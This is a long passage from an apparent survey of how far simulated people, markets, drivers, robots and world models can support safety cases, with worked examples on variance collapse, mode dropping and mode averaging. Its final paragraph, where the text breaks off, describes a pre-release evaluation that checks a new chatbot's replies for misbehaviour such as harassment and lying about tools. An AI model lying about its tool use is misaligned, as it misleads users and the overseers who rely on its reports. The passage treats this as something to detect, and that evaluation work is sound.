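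Longer personas helped only somewhat. In the Megastudy, the model explained 0.1% of deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. The record appears to help most when it is relevant to the question. The model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other subjects, even though people's stable reactions varied almost as much on those.

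Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, which raised the spread of its Megastudy answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7%, and the typical gap between its average answers and the human averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who checked only the spread would have judged the fine-tuned model much better.

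Three of the four datasets show variance collapse. The exception, ANES, contributed only four questions. The narrower spread is only part of the problem. When Ahn and colleagues compressed the human answers in the Megastudy to the same spread as the simulated ones, their skewness (how lopsided they were) still had a correlation of 0.75 with that of the original human answers. For the simulated answers, the correlation was only 0.40. The study did not count peaks, so its results don't show whether any of the simulated answers fell between two real groups.

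*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found the same narrowing in Europe. Each of its 14,000 synthetic respondents was based on one participant in the European Social Survey. Their answers were closer to the typical answer for their profile than those of real people with that profile, and barely tracked the answers of the participants they were based on.

### Effects reproduced, distributions missed

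Many researchers care less about individuals than about effects, such as whether a discount increases sales, and simulated respondents are better at predicting effects. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine laboratory experiments on business decisions with 11 language models. In one experiment, people playing managers had ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. Nearly all the models reproduced this bias, and one of the best, Qwen-72B, reproduced the results of seven of the nine experiments.

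The distributions were much less accurate. In the stock-ordering experiment, human orders covered a wide range while the models' orders clustered on a few values. Zhang and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. For LLaMA-70B, errors in the spread accounted for more than 70% of this distance in four experiments, a case of variance collapse. The researchers also mention missing modes, but they separate only errors in the mean from errors in the spread. Asking the model to reason before answering mostly shifted the mean and did little to correct the spread.

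The hardest experiments required people to learn from one another. In one, customers decided in turn whether to buy a product of unknown quality, and earlier purchases lengthened the wait. When some customers know the quality, a long wait suggests that the product is good, and a short wait suggests that it is bad. No model reproduced both inferences. Some drew only the first and treated a short wait as merely convenient, while the GPT models drew only the second. Simulating a bank run requires the same skill, because depositors judge a bank partly by what other depositors do.

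In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 survey of Korean noodle shoppers, which is unlikely to be in their training data. Several models predicted well which brand shoppers would choose under each of the survey's 12 promotions. But none predicted how many packs shoppers would buy as well as a baseline that ignored the promotion and repeated the overall human distribution. The baseline's Wasserstein distance was 0.64 packs, and the best model's was 1.47.

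The same survey contains a clear case of mode dropping. In four models, every simulated shopper bought something under every promotion. Their average error was only 4.8 percentage points because only about 5% of real shoppers bought nothing. If a simulation similarly left out the 5% of customers who misread a dosage, a safety test based on it would miss everyone it was meant to protect.

Even the average can be wrong when a question is unfamiliar. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgements and people's across 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in 30 of these scenarios. People disapproved of someone closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour, with an average rating of −2.36. With an elderly mosquito in place of the neighbour, their average rose to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's moved only from −3.47 to −3.28. The model's ratings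 of the mosquito scenario had a standard deviation of just 0.6, against 2.22 for people, so their narrow spread did not indicate that the average was wrong. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one may well respond to the change.

Website testing gives mixed results as well. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT's first clicks on screenshots with those of 3,431 real participants. The distributions differed significantly in 53% of tasks, but this does not show which fault was responsible. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs a user-testing platform, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

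### Questions that divide people

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that language models exaggerated party differences on political questions, where a mean between two peaks might be expected. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans from three surveys. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while the standard deviation within each party was only 0.41 to 0.91 times the real one. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three, was the most extreme on every measure.

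GPT-6.1-Sol more than doubled the gap between the parties and cut the spread within each by more than half, so its parties were roughly five times as far apart, in standard deviations, as the real ones. If real Democrats and Republicans are one standard deviation apart on some question, their combined answers form a single peak, with many people in the middle. The simulated answers would form two peaks with hardly anybody between them. A test that used this simulated population would overstate conflict and leave out most of the moderates.

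The common remedies that Bang and colleagues tried (higher temperatures, life stories and instructions to hold mixed views) added the wrong kind of variety, mostly making each simulated person answer more randomly. With Qwen, one of the models, personas who answered twice were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people. The researchers' own method gives each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and some departures from the party line. As with the rumour in the bank example, it draws the hidden cause once and keeps it for the whole rollout. On the main survey, this raised Qwen's consistency to 95% of the human level, with about the same error in the correlations between opinions as the noisier methods. The gains for GPT-6.1-Sol were only partial.

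All these personas included the person's party. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) tests the effect of removing political information from personas on a simulated social network. With full personas, the agents exaggerated the difference in warmth towards the two parties. Removing one marker, for how strongly the person felt about the parties, brought the gap to its real size, and removing more made it too small.

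This is the closest any of these studies comes to hiding the cause, and the groups do move closer together. But the gap between group averages might be small because each simulated person gives a lukewarm answer, which would be mode averaging, or because each gives a strong answer on a randomly chosen side. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) offers some support for lukewarm answers. People chose the ends of the scale 27% of the time and gpt-5.4-mini only 2.4%, and every model chose the midpoint at least as often as people did. It is unclear, however, whether people's answers to those questions had two peaks.

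In one example where real answers are known to have several peaks, the language model kept the peaks instead of averaging them. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from a game in which players choose a number. People and GPT-4 both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose the other numbers much less often than people did, which is variance collapse.

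None of these studies directly tests for mode averaging. Researchers could do so by choosing a question whose real answers form two peaks, leaving out of the personas the fact that separates the two groups, and counting how many simulated answers fall between the peaks. This would take little effort with existing survey data.

### Simulated users in conversation

A conversation has no obvious mean, so simulated users are harder to compare with real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. The researchers extracted each user's goal and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with an AI assistant. A language model then described how each user had behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. The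 researchers turned these descriptions into numerical vectors and grouped similar ones into 500 clusters.

Let *P*(*c*) be the share of real conversations in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones. The forward and backward divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

Both divergences are zero when the simulated and real shares match. The forward divergence grows when the simulator misses behaviour that real users show, and the backward divergence grows when it produces behaviour that they rarely show. Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's simulated customers leave out a medicine, but 50% of real customers do. The forward divergence is 0.51 and the backward divergence is 0.37. If no simulated customer leaves one out, the backward divergence rises only to 0.69, but the forward divergence becomes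 infinite. The forward divergence therefore detects mode dropping better. Mehri and colleagues add a small constant to every cluster to keep the result finite.

Two groups of real users also differ somewhat, so the researchers set a human baseline by comparing real users with others who had similar goals. Both divergences were about 0.025 for coding and 0.017 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, scored about 0.26 in both directions for coding and nearly 0.5 for writing, roughly ten and thirty times the baseline. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, did better on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

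The similar scores in both directions indicate that the simulators missed some real behaviour and produced some that real users don't show. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too few terse, businesslike users who give orders, and too many greetings and thanks. This is closer to mode dropping than to averaging, since effusive gratitude is not obviously a blend of real groups.

Agreement between simulators is weak evidence that they are realistic, because many of the 24 simulators behaved much more like one another than like real users. Randomly alternating between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the distance from real users on coding by only about 8%. Combining two simulators that behaved alike did not help.

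Mehri and colleagues measured the users, but a safety case also depends on how unrealistic users change the test result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same agent.

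The simulators created what Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". They gave the agent more information at the start, rarely expressed annoyance and often tried another approach when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and 77.8% with the most favourable simulators. A developer who relied on those simulators would estimate a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of about two fifths.

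These customers were too uniform as well as too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. The fall from 29% to 1% means that short messages almost disappeared, rather than everybody changing a little. The simulators therefore showed two of the three faults, variance collapse and mode dropping.

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct a simulator by telling it how real customers had behaved. Some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human benchmark is also limited, because the participants were paid to play a role and only three people attempted each task. Success was hard to score too, since the automatic check marked some conversations as failures but participants judged about 71% of them successful.

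### What simulated people can support in a safety case

The best argument for simulated people is that they are quick and often right about averages and effects. A company can try 50 versions of a warning label overnight and show the best three to real people. More detailed personas may also improve the distributions. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave models long life stories written as interviews. This brought the simulated distributions up to 87% closer to human ones and reproduced the size of partisans' biases towards each other.

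Not every question requires a realistic range of people. Wu and colleagues point out that segregated neighbourhoods can emerge in simulations whose residents are all much alike. They advise researchers to choose checks that suit the claim being made, and to claim only broad collective patterns if the simulated population varies too little. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed had explicitly assessed this variation.

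A failure in simulation is more useful to a safety case than a pass. If the pharmacy's assistant recommends a dangerous combination to a simulated customer, engineers can check whether a real customer might write the same messages, and fix the fault. A thousand safe conversations support a claim about real customers only if there is evidence that the simulator produces difficult customers about as often as they occur in reality.

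Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice to 1% of customers who list all their medicines and 30% of those who leave one out. If 10% of simulated customers leave one out, the measured failure rate is 3.9%, but if half of real customers do, the real rate is 15.5%. If the pharmacy learns the real share from a sample of actual chats, it can instruct the simulator to play each type of customer and weight the two failure rates by how common each type really is. This corrects the overall rate only if the assistant fails equally often with simulated and real customers of the same type.

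Weighting also works only for groups someone has thought of. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. For the pharmacy, those people should be real patients with their own medicine cabinets, because actors following a script would mention whatever the script listed.

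## Simulated markets and financial crises

In a market, each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does, whereas the pharmacy's customers decide what to mention without regard to what other customers write. A depositor does best to leave money in the bank if they expect the others to stay calm, but to withdraw before them if they expect the others to withdraw. The same interest rates and accounts can therefore precede either a quiet year or a run.

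### A sound bank with two possible futures

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a run can ruin a healthy bank. In their model, the bank lets customers withdraw at any time but invests their money in long-term projects, which are worth much less if the bank has to end them early.

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a version with numbers. A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank's projects return $2 per dollar after two periods, but only $1 if it stops them after one. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money after one period and the other 75 can wait, but the bank cannot tell which are which. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If a share *f* of depositors does so, each of those who wait receives

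$$r_2(f) = \frac{2\,(1 - 1.28f)}{1-f}$$

| Early withdrawals | Payment for waiting | Better choice for a patient depositor |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | Wait |
| 50 | $1.44 | Wait |
| 75 | $0.32 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | Nothing | Withdraw |

If the patient depositors expect only 25 withdrawals, they wait, and there are 25 withdrawals. If they expect everyone to withdraw, they withdraw too, and the bank fails. Economists call both outcomes equilibria, because in each one nobody can do better by changing course alone. The tipping point between them is an expected withdrawal rate of 56.25%.

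Anything that all depositors notice can determine whether they run on the bank. Diamond and Dybvig's examples include a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and "even sunspots". A simulator given complete data on the bank's accounts could still miss the cause of a run.

Here the depositors' incentives create the gap between calm years and runs, which was an assumption in the earlier deposit arithmetic. If one year in ten brings a run, the mean is 32.5 withdrawals. But if people expected about that many, waiting would pay $1.73, so every patient depositor would wait. Withdrawal totals between 25 and 100 do not last, because depositors who expect them push the total towards one end or the other.

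### The reply from global games

A model with two equilibria does not assign a probability to either. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, attribute this largely to the questionable assumptions that the bank's condition is common knowledge and that people know what others will do in equilibrium. If depositors instead rely on slightly inaccurate private signals, each condition of the bank leads to only one outcome. Economists call such models global games.

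In a simplified example, a bank survives if the share of depositors who withdraw is no larger than the bank's strength, θ. Withdrawing pays $1 for certain. Waiting pays $1.25 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. If everyone knows that θ is 0.5, there is one equilibrium in which all depositors wait and another in which they all withdraw in a run.

Now let each depositor observe θ with a small private error. Depositors withdraw if their signals suggest that the bank will fail even without withdrawals. Those with slightly better signals know that many others have probably seen worse ones, so they withdraw too, and the same reasoning then applies to depositors with still better signals. Depositors stay if their signals suggest that the bank could survive even if everyone withdrew, which reassures those with slightly worse signals. The two chains of reasoning meet at one threshold, θ*.

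A depositor whose signal falls exactly on the threshold has no idea how many others saw something worse. If the errors are very small, any share from zero to 100% is equally likely, so the bank survives with probability θ*. This depositor is indifferent between waiting and withdrawing when

$$1.25\,\theta^* = 1, \qquad \theta^* = 0.8$$

A bank that could survive the withdrawal of 79% of its deposits therefore still suffers a run.

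This removes the sunspots but keeps the two groups of outcomes. Suppose a simulator's inputs show only that θ is between 0.7 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. In half of these cases nearly everyone withdraws, and in the other half hardly anyone does. The mean withdrawal rate is 50%, which almost never happens. The hidden cause is now the bank's exact strength, which a developer could estimate more precisely with better accounts, whereas no audit would reveal a sunspot.

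The single outcome also depends on the signals staying private. If everyone learns the same thing precisely enough from a market price or an announcement, both equilibria can return.

### Two peaks in American growth

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics*, looked for separate outcomes in American data from 1973 to early 2019. For each quarter they took the growth of real GDP and an index of financial conditions, which combines 105 measures of money, debt, share and banking markets. Their forecast for the next quarter is

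$$\hat p(y \mid x)=\frac{\sum_t K(y-y_t)\,K(x-x_t)}{\sum_t K(x-x_t)}$$

Here *x* is the present pair of values, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the pair in some past quarter, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the pair that followed it. *K* is a bell curve that gives the most weight to the past quarters most like the present. The forecast is a blend of small bumps, one for the pair that followed each past quarter. If similar quarters were followed by two different outcomes, the forecast can have two peaks.

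The distribution usually had one peak and was roughly normal in shape. Extra peaks appeared when financial conditions were tight: in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve was forcing inflation down, around the 1987 stock market crash, during the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund LTCM, and from late 2007.

The forecast distribution for the fourth quarter of 2008, based on data up to the third quarter, had two peaks. One was near zero growth with average financial conditions, and the larger one was at lower growth with tighter conditions. A mean forecast falls between the peaks, so it predicts worse conditions than the good outcome would bring and milder conditions than the bad one would.

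The choice of model can hide the second peak. A linear model, in which a shock has the same effect whether credit is easy or tight, predicted a single peak in 2008 even when Adrian and colleagues let its errors follow any distribution.

Adrian and colleagues' own method did less well without hindsight. When they gave it only the data up to each date, the second peak in the financial crisis appeared a quarter later and understated how tight conditions would become. Its one-quarter forecasts during the crisis also scored worse than those of the linear models, because it gave such an extreme event a very low probability. They explain that the method can predict both kinds of outcome only if both have already occurred in its data. Most learned simulators have the same limitation.

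The sample is also small, at about 185 quarters. Only about nine of these fall in the tightest 5% of financial conditions, and nine quarters could form two clusters by chance. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024) offer some reassurance in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, because they found several peaks with a different method. They predicted 19 quantiles of growth, which are the values that growth should fall below with given probabilities, and let these determine the shape of the forecast. Earlier researchers had fitted a single-peaked curve to four quantiles. In tests on artificial data with one peak, the new method rarely produced extra peaks unless the sample was very small.

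Mitchell and colleagues found fainter peaks for the financial crisis out of sample, and they warn that the peaks may depend on the choice of predictors. With better predictors, the whole forecast might shift towards lower growth in a recession instead of developing several peaks. Adding more predictors made the forecasts more accurate and perhaps more symmetric, but some evidence of several peaks remained.

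Allowing for several peaks hardly changed average accuracy, because periods with more than one peak are rare and short. A developer choosing between simulators by average score would therefore have little reason to prefer the one that included the crisis.

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, are much more sceptical and consider recessions "fundamentally unforecastable". They studied 13 advanced economies and concluded that the data contain little information about the distribution of growth beyond its mean. Financial variables added little to forecasts that already included indicators of the real economy.

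This is a good reason to distrust a precise probability of crisis, but the mean is not a safe substitute. The evidence for two peaks in 2008 is suggestive, and strong enough that assuming only one in a safety case should require justification. It doesn't show whether Diamond and Dybvig's account or Morris and Shin's is correct, since Adrian and colleagues point out that strong amplification can produce several peaks even when there is only one equilibrium.

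### Learned simulators of order books

Most learned market simulators work on a much shorter timescale than that of GDP. They generate a limit order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *FlowLOB* (2026) describes one such model, trained on eight securities from the Hong Kong exchange. The paper notes that each traded instrument has only one historical path, and developers want many more on which to test trading programs.

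One path also gives very little evidence about crashes. If a market crashes at random once in ten years on average, a year of recordings has about a 90% chance of containing no crash. Adding securities from the same exchange helps less than it seems to, because a crash tends to hit them all on the same day.

Researchers usually test a simulated market's realism against "stylised facts", regularities that turn up in most markets. For example, turbulent periods cluster together, as do calm ones, and large price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies. *TradeFM* uses such facts to test a closed loop. The model predicts a trade, a rule-based exchange executes it, and the new state of the market goes back into the model. The developers checked the exchange on its own against stylised facts before using it to judge the model.

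A market simulator needs a closed loop to produce a crash, because falling prices have to be able to cause more selling. But stylised facts are statistics of price histories that consist mostly of ordinary trading, so a simulator could match them and still produce no crashes, or produce them at the wrong rate.

*Painting the market* (2025) shows that a model can have this kind of weakness despite a good benchmark result. Its model achieved the best results on LOB-Bench, a standard benchmark for order-book generators, but had trouble generalising. It also had trouble with large-tick stocks, whose smallest permitted price change is large relative to their price. Simulating a crash requires generalisation, because a crash takes the order book into states that the training data may barely cover.

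A more direct test is market impact, the effect of an order on the price. In real markets, impact follows roughly a square-root law, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks impact in generative order-book models. A simulated market that barely reacts to a huge sale would make a dangerous trading program look harmless.

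*A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) lists flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in price, among the reasons to simulate order books. In a Hawkes process, each order temporarily raises the chance of further orders, which produces realistic bursts of trading. The simplest version is stable only if each order triggers fewer than one further order on average. If it triggers 0.9, the average burst is about ten orders long, and if it triggers 0.99, about 100. These bursts always die out, however long they become. Beyond the depositors' tipping point, by contrast, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw, until none are left.

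Other simulations use language models as traders. Each agent reads a description of an investor along with prices and news, and replies with an order. Traders constantly have to infer what others know from their actions, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on queues did this poorly.

Agents that share one language model might also all sell at once because the model tends to give them the same answer. A developer could check for this by rerunning a simulated crash with the agents unable to see prices or one another's trades. If they all still sell, the crash did not come from the feedback that causes real crashes.

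### When a new policy changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any simulator trained on records from before the change.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, for example, government deposit insurance removes the reason to run, so the run equilibrium disappears. A simulator trained on uninsured banks would still predict runs after insurance was introduced. One trained on insured banks could make the more dangerous mistake of predicting that abolishing the insurance would make no difference. If the guarantee is credible and the number of people who need their money early is predictable, the government never has to pay, so the training data would contain no payouts.

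The same problem arises with a bank's own rules. In Diamond's example, the bank could announce that it will stop paying after 50 withdrawals. Depositors who wait would then be sure of at least $1.44, so patient depositors would have no reason to run, and the bank would never reach the limit.

Policies can also create new risks. Diamond and Dybvig warn that if banks expect a rescue whenever many of them fail together, they all have an incentive to take the same interest-rate risk. Banks that once faced separate risks would then share one, and that shared risk would not appear in any data from before the policy.

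The American growth data have this problem too. Adrian and colleagues suspect that the economy returned to the good peak after every crisis in their sample because the government acted aggressively, and that the Great Depression shows what can happen when it does not. A simulator trained on those decades would learn that crises pass, but not that recovery may depend on intervention.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

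Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of a bank run can cause the event it predicts. Diamond observes that a newspaper story about a weak bank could cause a run even if many depositors knew the story was false, since they might expect others to act on it. In Morris and Shin's analysis, public information also carries disproportionate weight compared with private information.

Suppose a regulator publishes a simulator's mean forecast for Diamond's bank, and the depositors believe it. If the chance of a run is 10%, the forecast is 32.5 withdrawals. This is below the tipping point, so the patient depositors wait and only 25 people withdraw. If the chance is 50%, the forecast is 62.5 withdrawals. This is above the tipping point, so everyone withdraws, and publishing the forecast has turned an even chance of a run into a certainty. The patient depositors switch from waiting to withdrawing when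 the chance of a run passes about 42%.

Both of these forecasts are wrong. The regulator could instead publish either of two accurate ones, because a forecast of 25 withdrawals would produce 25 and a forecast of 100 would produce 100. Accuracy after publication therefore cannot show which forecast was right beforehand, or whether the forecaster caused the disaster it predicted. A safety case for a published forecasting system needs to treat the public's reaction as part of the system.

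### What structural models can add

Structural models offer a partial answer to both problems. They start from what people want and know, and derive behaviour from that, so they can calculate the effect of a rule that has never been in force. In the global-game example, suppose the government promises 50 cents to anyone who waits and finds that the bank has failed. The depositor at the threshold is now indifferent when

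$$1.25\,\theta^* + 0.5\,(1-\theta^*) = 1, \qquad \theta^* \approx 0.67$$

The promise prevents runs on banks with strengths between 0.67 and 0.8. A promise of the full dollar would lower the threshold to zero, so a run could no longer destroy a bank that would otherwise survive. A simulator trained only on uninsured banks cannot learn either result from its data. A structural model can also include a published forecast in what people know.

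Storm (2021), in *Cordon of Conformity*, discusses a proposal by David Vines and Samuel Wills to study the causes of multiple equilibria in very simple models and then build them into the large structural models of mainstream economists. Storm argues that those large models are not the future of macroeconomics.

Another option is an agent-based model, which gives each simulated trader explicit rules, so a developer can change a rule and watch the effect spread through the market. According to *FlowLOB*, these models are easy to interpret and steer but reproduce only some of the stylised facts. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) describes a market generator built directly from assumptions about order flow and price impact. Its developers acknowledge that it omits much order-book detail and suggest combining it with a model learned from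 data.

Such a combination could suit a safety case, but it would still not provide a reliable probability of crisis. Diamond and Dybvig's model shows that a run is possible without giving its frequency, and the threshold in a global game is only as accurate as the assumed payoffs and signals. Supervisory stress tests can avoid the need for a probability by prescribing a bad outcome and checking whether the bank survives it. For Diamond's bank, that means testing 100 withdrawals as well as 25, however unlikely they are according to the simulator.

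## Simulated drivers, robots and AI deployments

A bank supervisor can prescribe a run because its form is well known, but traffic outcomes often diverge depending on something harder to prescribe, such as whether an oncoming driver intends to give way. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* notes that an automated car cannot observe other road users' intentions and has to infer them from how they move. Many simulated drivers are built by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy what recorded drivers did in each situation. For continuous actions such as braking, developers typically train the network to minimise squared error.

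### The driver who half yields

Suppose an automated car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which is 40 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 metres per second. Half of all drivers keep going and arrive after 4 seconds. The other half brake steadily, losing 2 metres per second every second, and stop 15 metres short. At first the two kinds of driver look identical, so a simulator trained on squared error gives every driver the average braking, half as hard. The simulated car then reaches the crossing when

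$$10t - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 = 40, \qquad t \approx 5.5 \text{ seconds}$$

No real driver behaves like this. The company uses the simulator to compare two versions of the planner, the software that decides when the automated car moves. The hasty planner turns at once and needs 5 seconds to clear the crossing. The careful planner watches for one second and turns only if the other car has slowed by at least half a metre per second. If it turns, it clears the crossing after 6 seconds in total.

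| Planner | Real driver who keeps going | Real driver who yields | Simulated driver who half yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | Crash | Safe | Safe |
| Careful | Safe, because it waits | Safe | Crash |

The planner that would crash in half of real encounters passes in simulation, while the careful planner, which is safe in all of them, fails. The simulated driver half-yields, slowing enough that the careful planner starts its turn but not enough for it to finish.

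Drawing each driver's action at random instead of averaging helps only if the simulator draws the driver's intention once and keeps it for the whole approach, as with the rumour in the bank example. A simulator that chose ten times a second between braking and going would brake about half the time, and nearly every simulated car would still arrive after about 5.5 seconds.

Feedback might also move the driver model away from the average and towards a real outcome. In an open-loop simulation, the model fixes its whole path from the first observation, while in a closed-loop one it receives an updated scene at every step. With those updates, a simulated car that happened to slow slightly more than average would look more like a yielding car, and the model might brake harder. But an experiment with a surgical robot shows that frequent updates do not always stop a model from averaging.

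### Robots that may choose one side

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to grasp bowel tissue in a model of a human abdomen. A sensitive area, representing something like a tumour, lay between two safe places to grasp. The robot learned from 90 demonstrations, 45 on each side. The researchers then tested each policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) in 20 trials.

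| Policy | Sides it used | Successful grasps | Trials that went into the sensitive area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (one best guess) | Neither | 0 | 20 |
| Policy that collapsed to one side | One | 17 | 2 |
| Flow policy (turns random noise into a movement) | Both, equally | 19 | 1 |
| Another policy that draws at random | Both, almost equally | 13 | 3 |

The regression policy averaged the two approaches and headed for the sensitive area every time, even though it replanned after every two movements. With only twenty trials, the difference between 17 and 19 successes could be due to chance, but regression clearly failed.

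For a robot that does the grasping, the one-sided policy looks better than the two-sided one, because it succeeded in 85% of trials rather than 65%. But suppose an engineer uses these policies to simulate a human surgeon, to test whether a second robot arm keeps out of the surgeon's way. The one-sided policy would never send the surgeon's hand to the other side, so the test would leave out half of the situations that the second arm will meet. The two-sided policy would include both. As in the earlier racing example, a machine can do the task using only one side, but a simulator of others has to cover both, so developers should not choose a simulator by its success at the task.

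A single training setting can decide whether a policy keeps both sides. Some policies get their variety from a latent code, a few numbers that the policy draws at random and converts into a movement. During training, a second network sees the demonstrated movement and produces a code for it. A penalty, with strength β, discourages codes that depend on the movement, so that codes drawn blindly later on will resemble those used in training. But the code has to carry the choice of route. To reproduce *K* equally likely routes without error, it needs at least this much information:

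$$I(A;Z \mid S) \geq \log K$$

Datres and colleagues varied the penalty in a simulated task with two routes around obstacles. *A* is the movement, *Z* is the code and *S* is what the robot observes. For two routes, the minimum is log 2, or about 0.693.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Information about the route in the code | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.693 | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.691 | 96.5% |
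| 0.1 | 0.566 | 90.1% |
| 0.31 | 0.108 | 17.4% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 0% |

With a strong penalty, the latent code no longer records the route and the policy never succeeds. ACT, an existing robot policy of this kind, uses a default penalty of 10. Datres and colleagues expect that this will usually leave ACT with one mode.

Flow policies have no such penalty, but they can still produce outputs between the real options because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. As the noise changes from values that produce a left turn to values that produce a right turn, the output has to cross the gap between the two. The more gradually it crosses, the more samples land in the gap. On two simulated tasks with 16 routes each, the flow policy found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 44% and 49% of attempts. A simulator can therefore include every real mode and still produce many impossible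 outcomes.

Standard robot benchmarks would reveal little mode averaging, because their demonstrations rarely split between different actions in the same situation. Datres and colleagues estimated an average of 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation in five of these benchmarks, compared with up to 2.3 for the tissue task, which has two. On a benchmark in which a robot pushes two blocks to their targets, the regression policy achieved 1.99 out of 2 goals, while the flow policy had fallen to 0.47 by the end of training. Scores on such benchmarks, when cited in a safety case, therefore do not show whether a policy averages modes.

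### World models with a single future

World models are learned simulators that predict how a scene will develop. Many are deterministic, so they return the same single future every time. In *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) tested them in an artificial world where every possible future is known. A red square and a blue ball move around a box. Whenever one hits a wall, it is equally likely to bounce normally or go back the way it came. Each collision can double the number of futures, so seven can produce 128.

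Mode averaging raises the precision error, which is the average distance from each prediction to the nearest possible future. Mode dropping raises the recall error, which is the average distance from each possible future to the nearest prediction.

| Model | Precision error | Recall error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| Earlier model that samples futures | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| FlowWM, the researchers' own sampling model | 4.35 | 4.28 |
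| Real futures, measured the same way | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The deterministic model had the same network design as FlowWM, so most of its precision error probably arises because it produces only one prediction. But random sampling alone is not enough, since the earlier sampling model did little better than the deterministic one.

Porcher and colleagues also used Waymo's driving recordings, in which a vehicle may brake or continue. They had the models predict the next 1.2 seconds, then ran an object detector on the predicted scenes to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The detector's accuracy scored 15.2 on the deterministic model's scenes, 20.9 on FlowWM's and 65.1 on the real ones. The deterministic model's errors also grew faster as it predicted further ahead.

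These driving results make the sampling model look better than it is, because the researchers counted only the best of its three attempts. A developer testing a car does not know which of three simulated futures will come true. A safety test also needs each future to appear about as often as it does in reality, which a best-of-three score does not measure. FlowWM does not take a car's actions as an input, so the experiments do not show how much a planner's test results would improve.

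### Replaying conversations with a new model

A chatbot's surroundings are its conversations and tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with an unreleased model. The researchers picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message and had the new model write the next reply. The method needs no simulated user, because a real person wrote the message. A language model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment and lying about tools. After the release, the researchers applied the same checks to real replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

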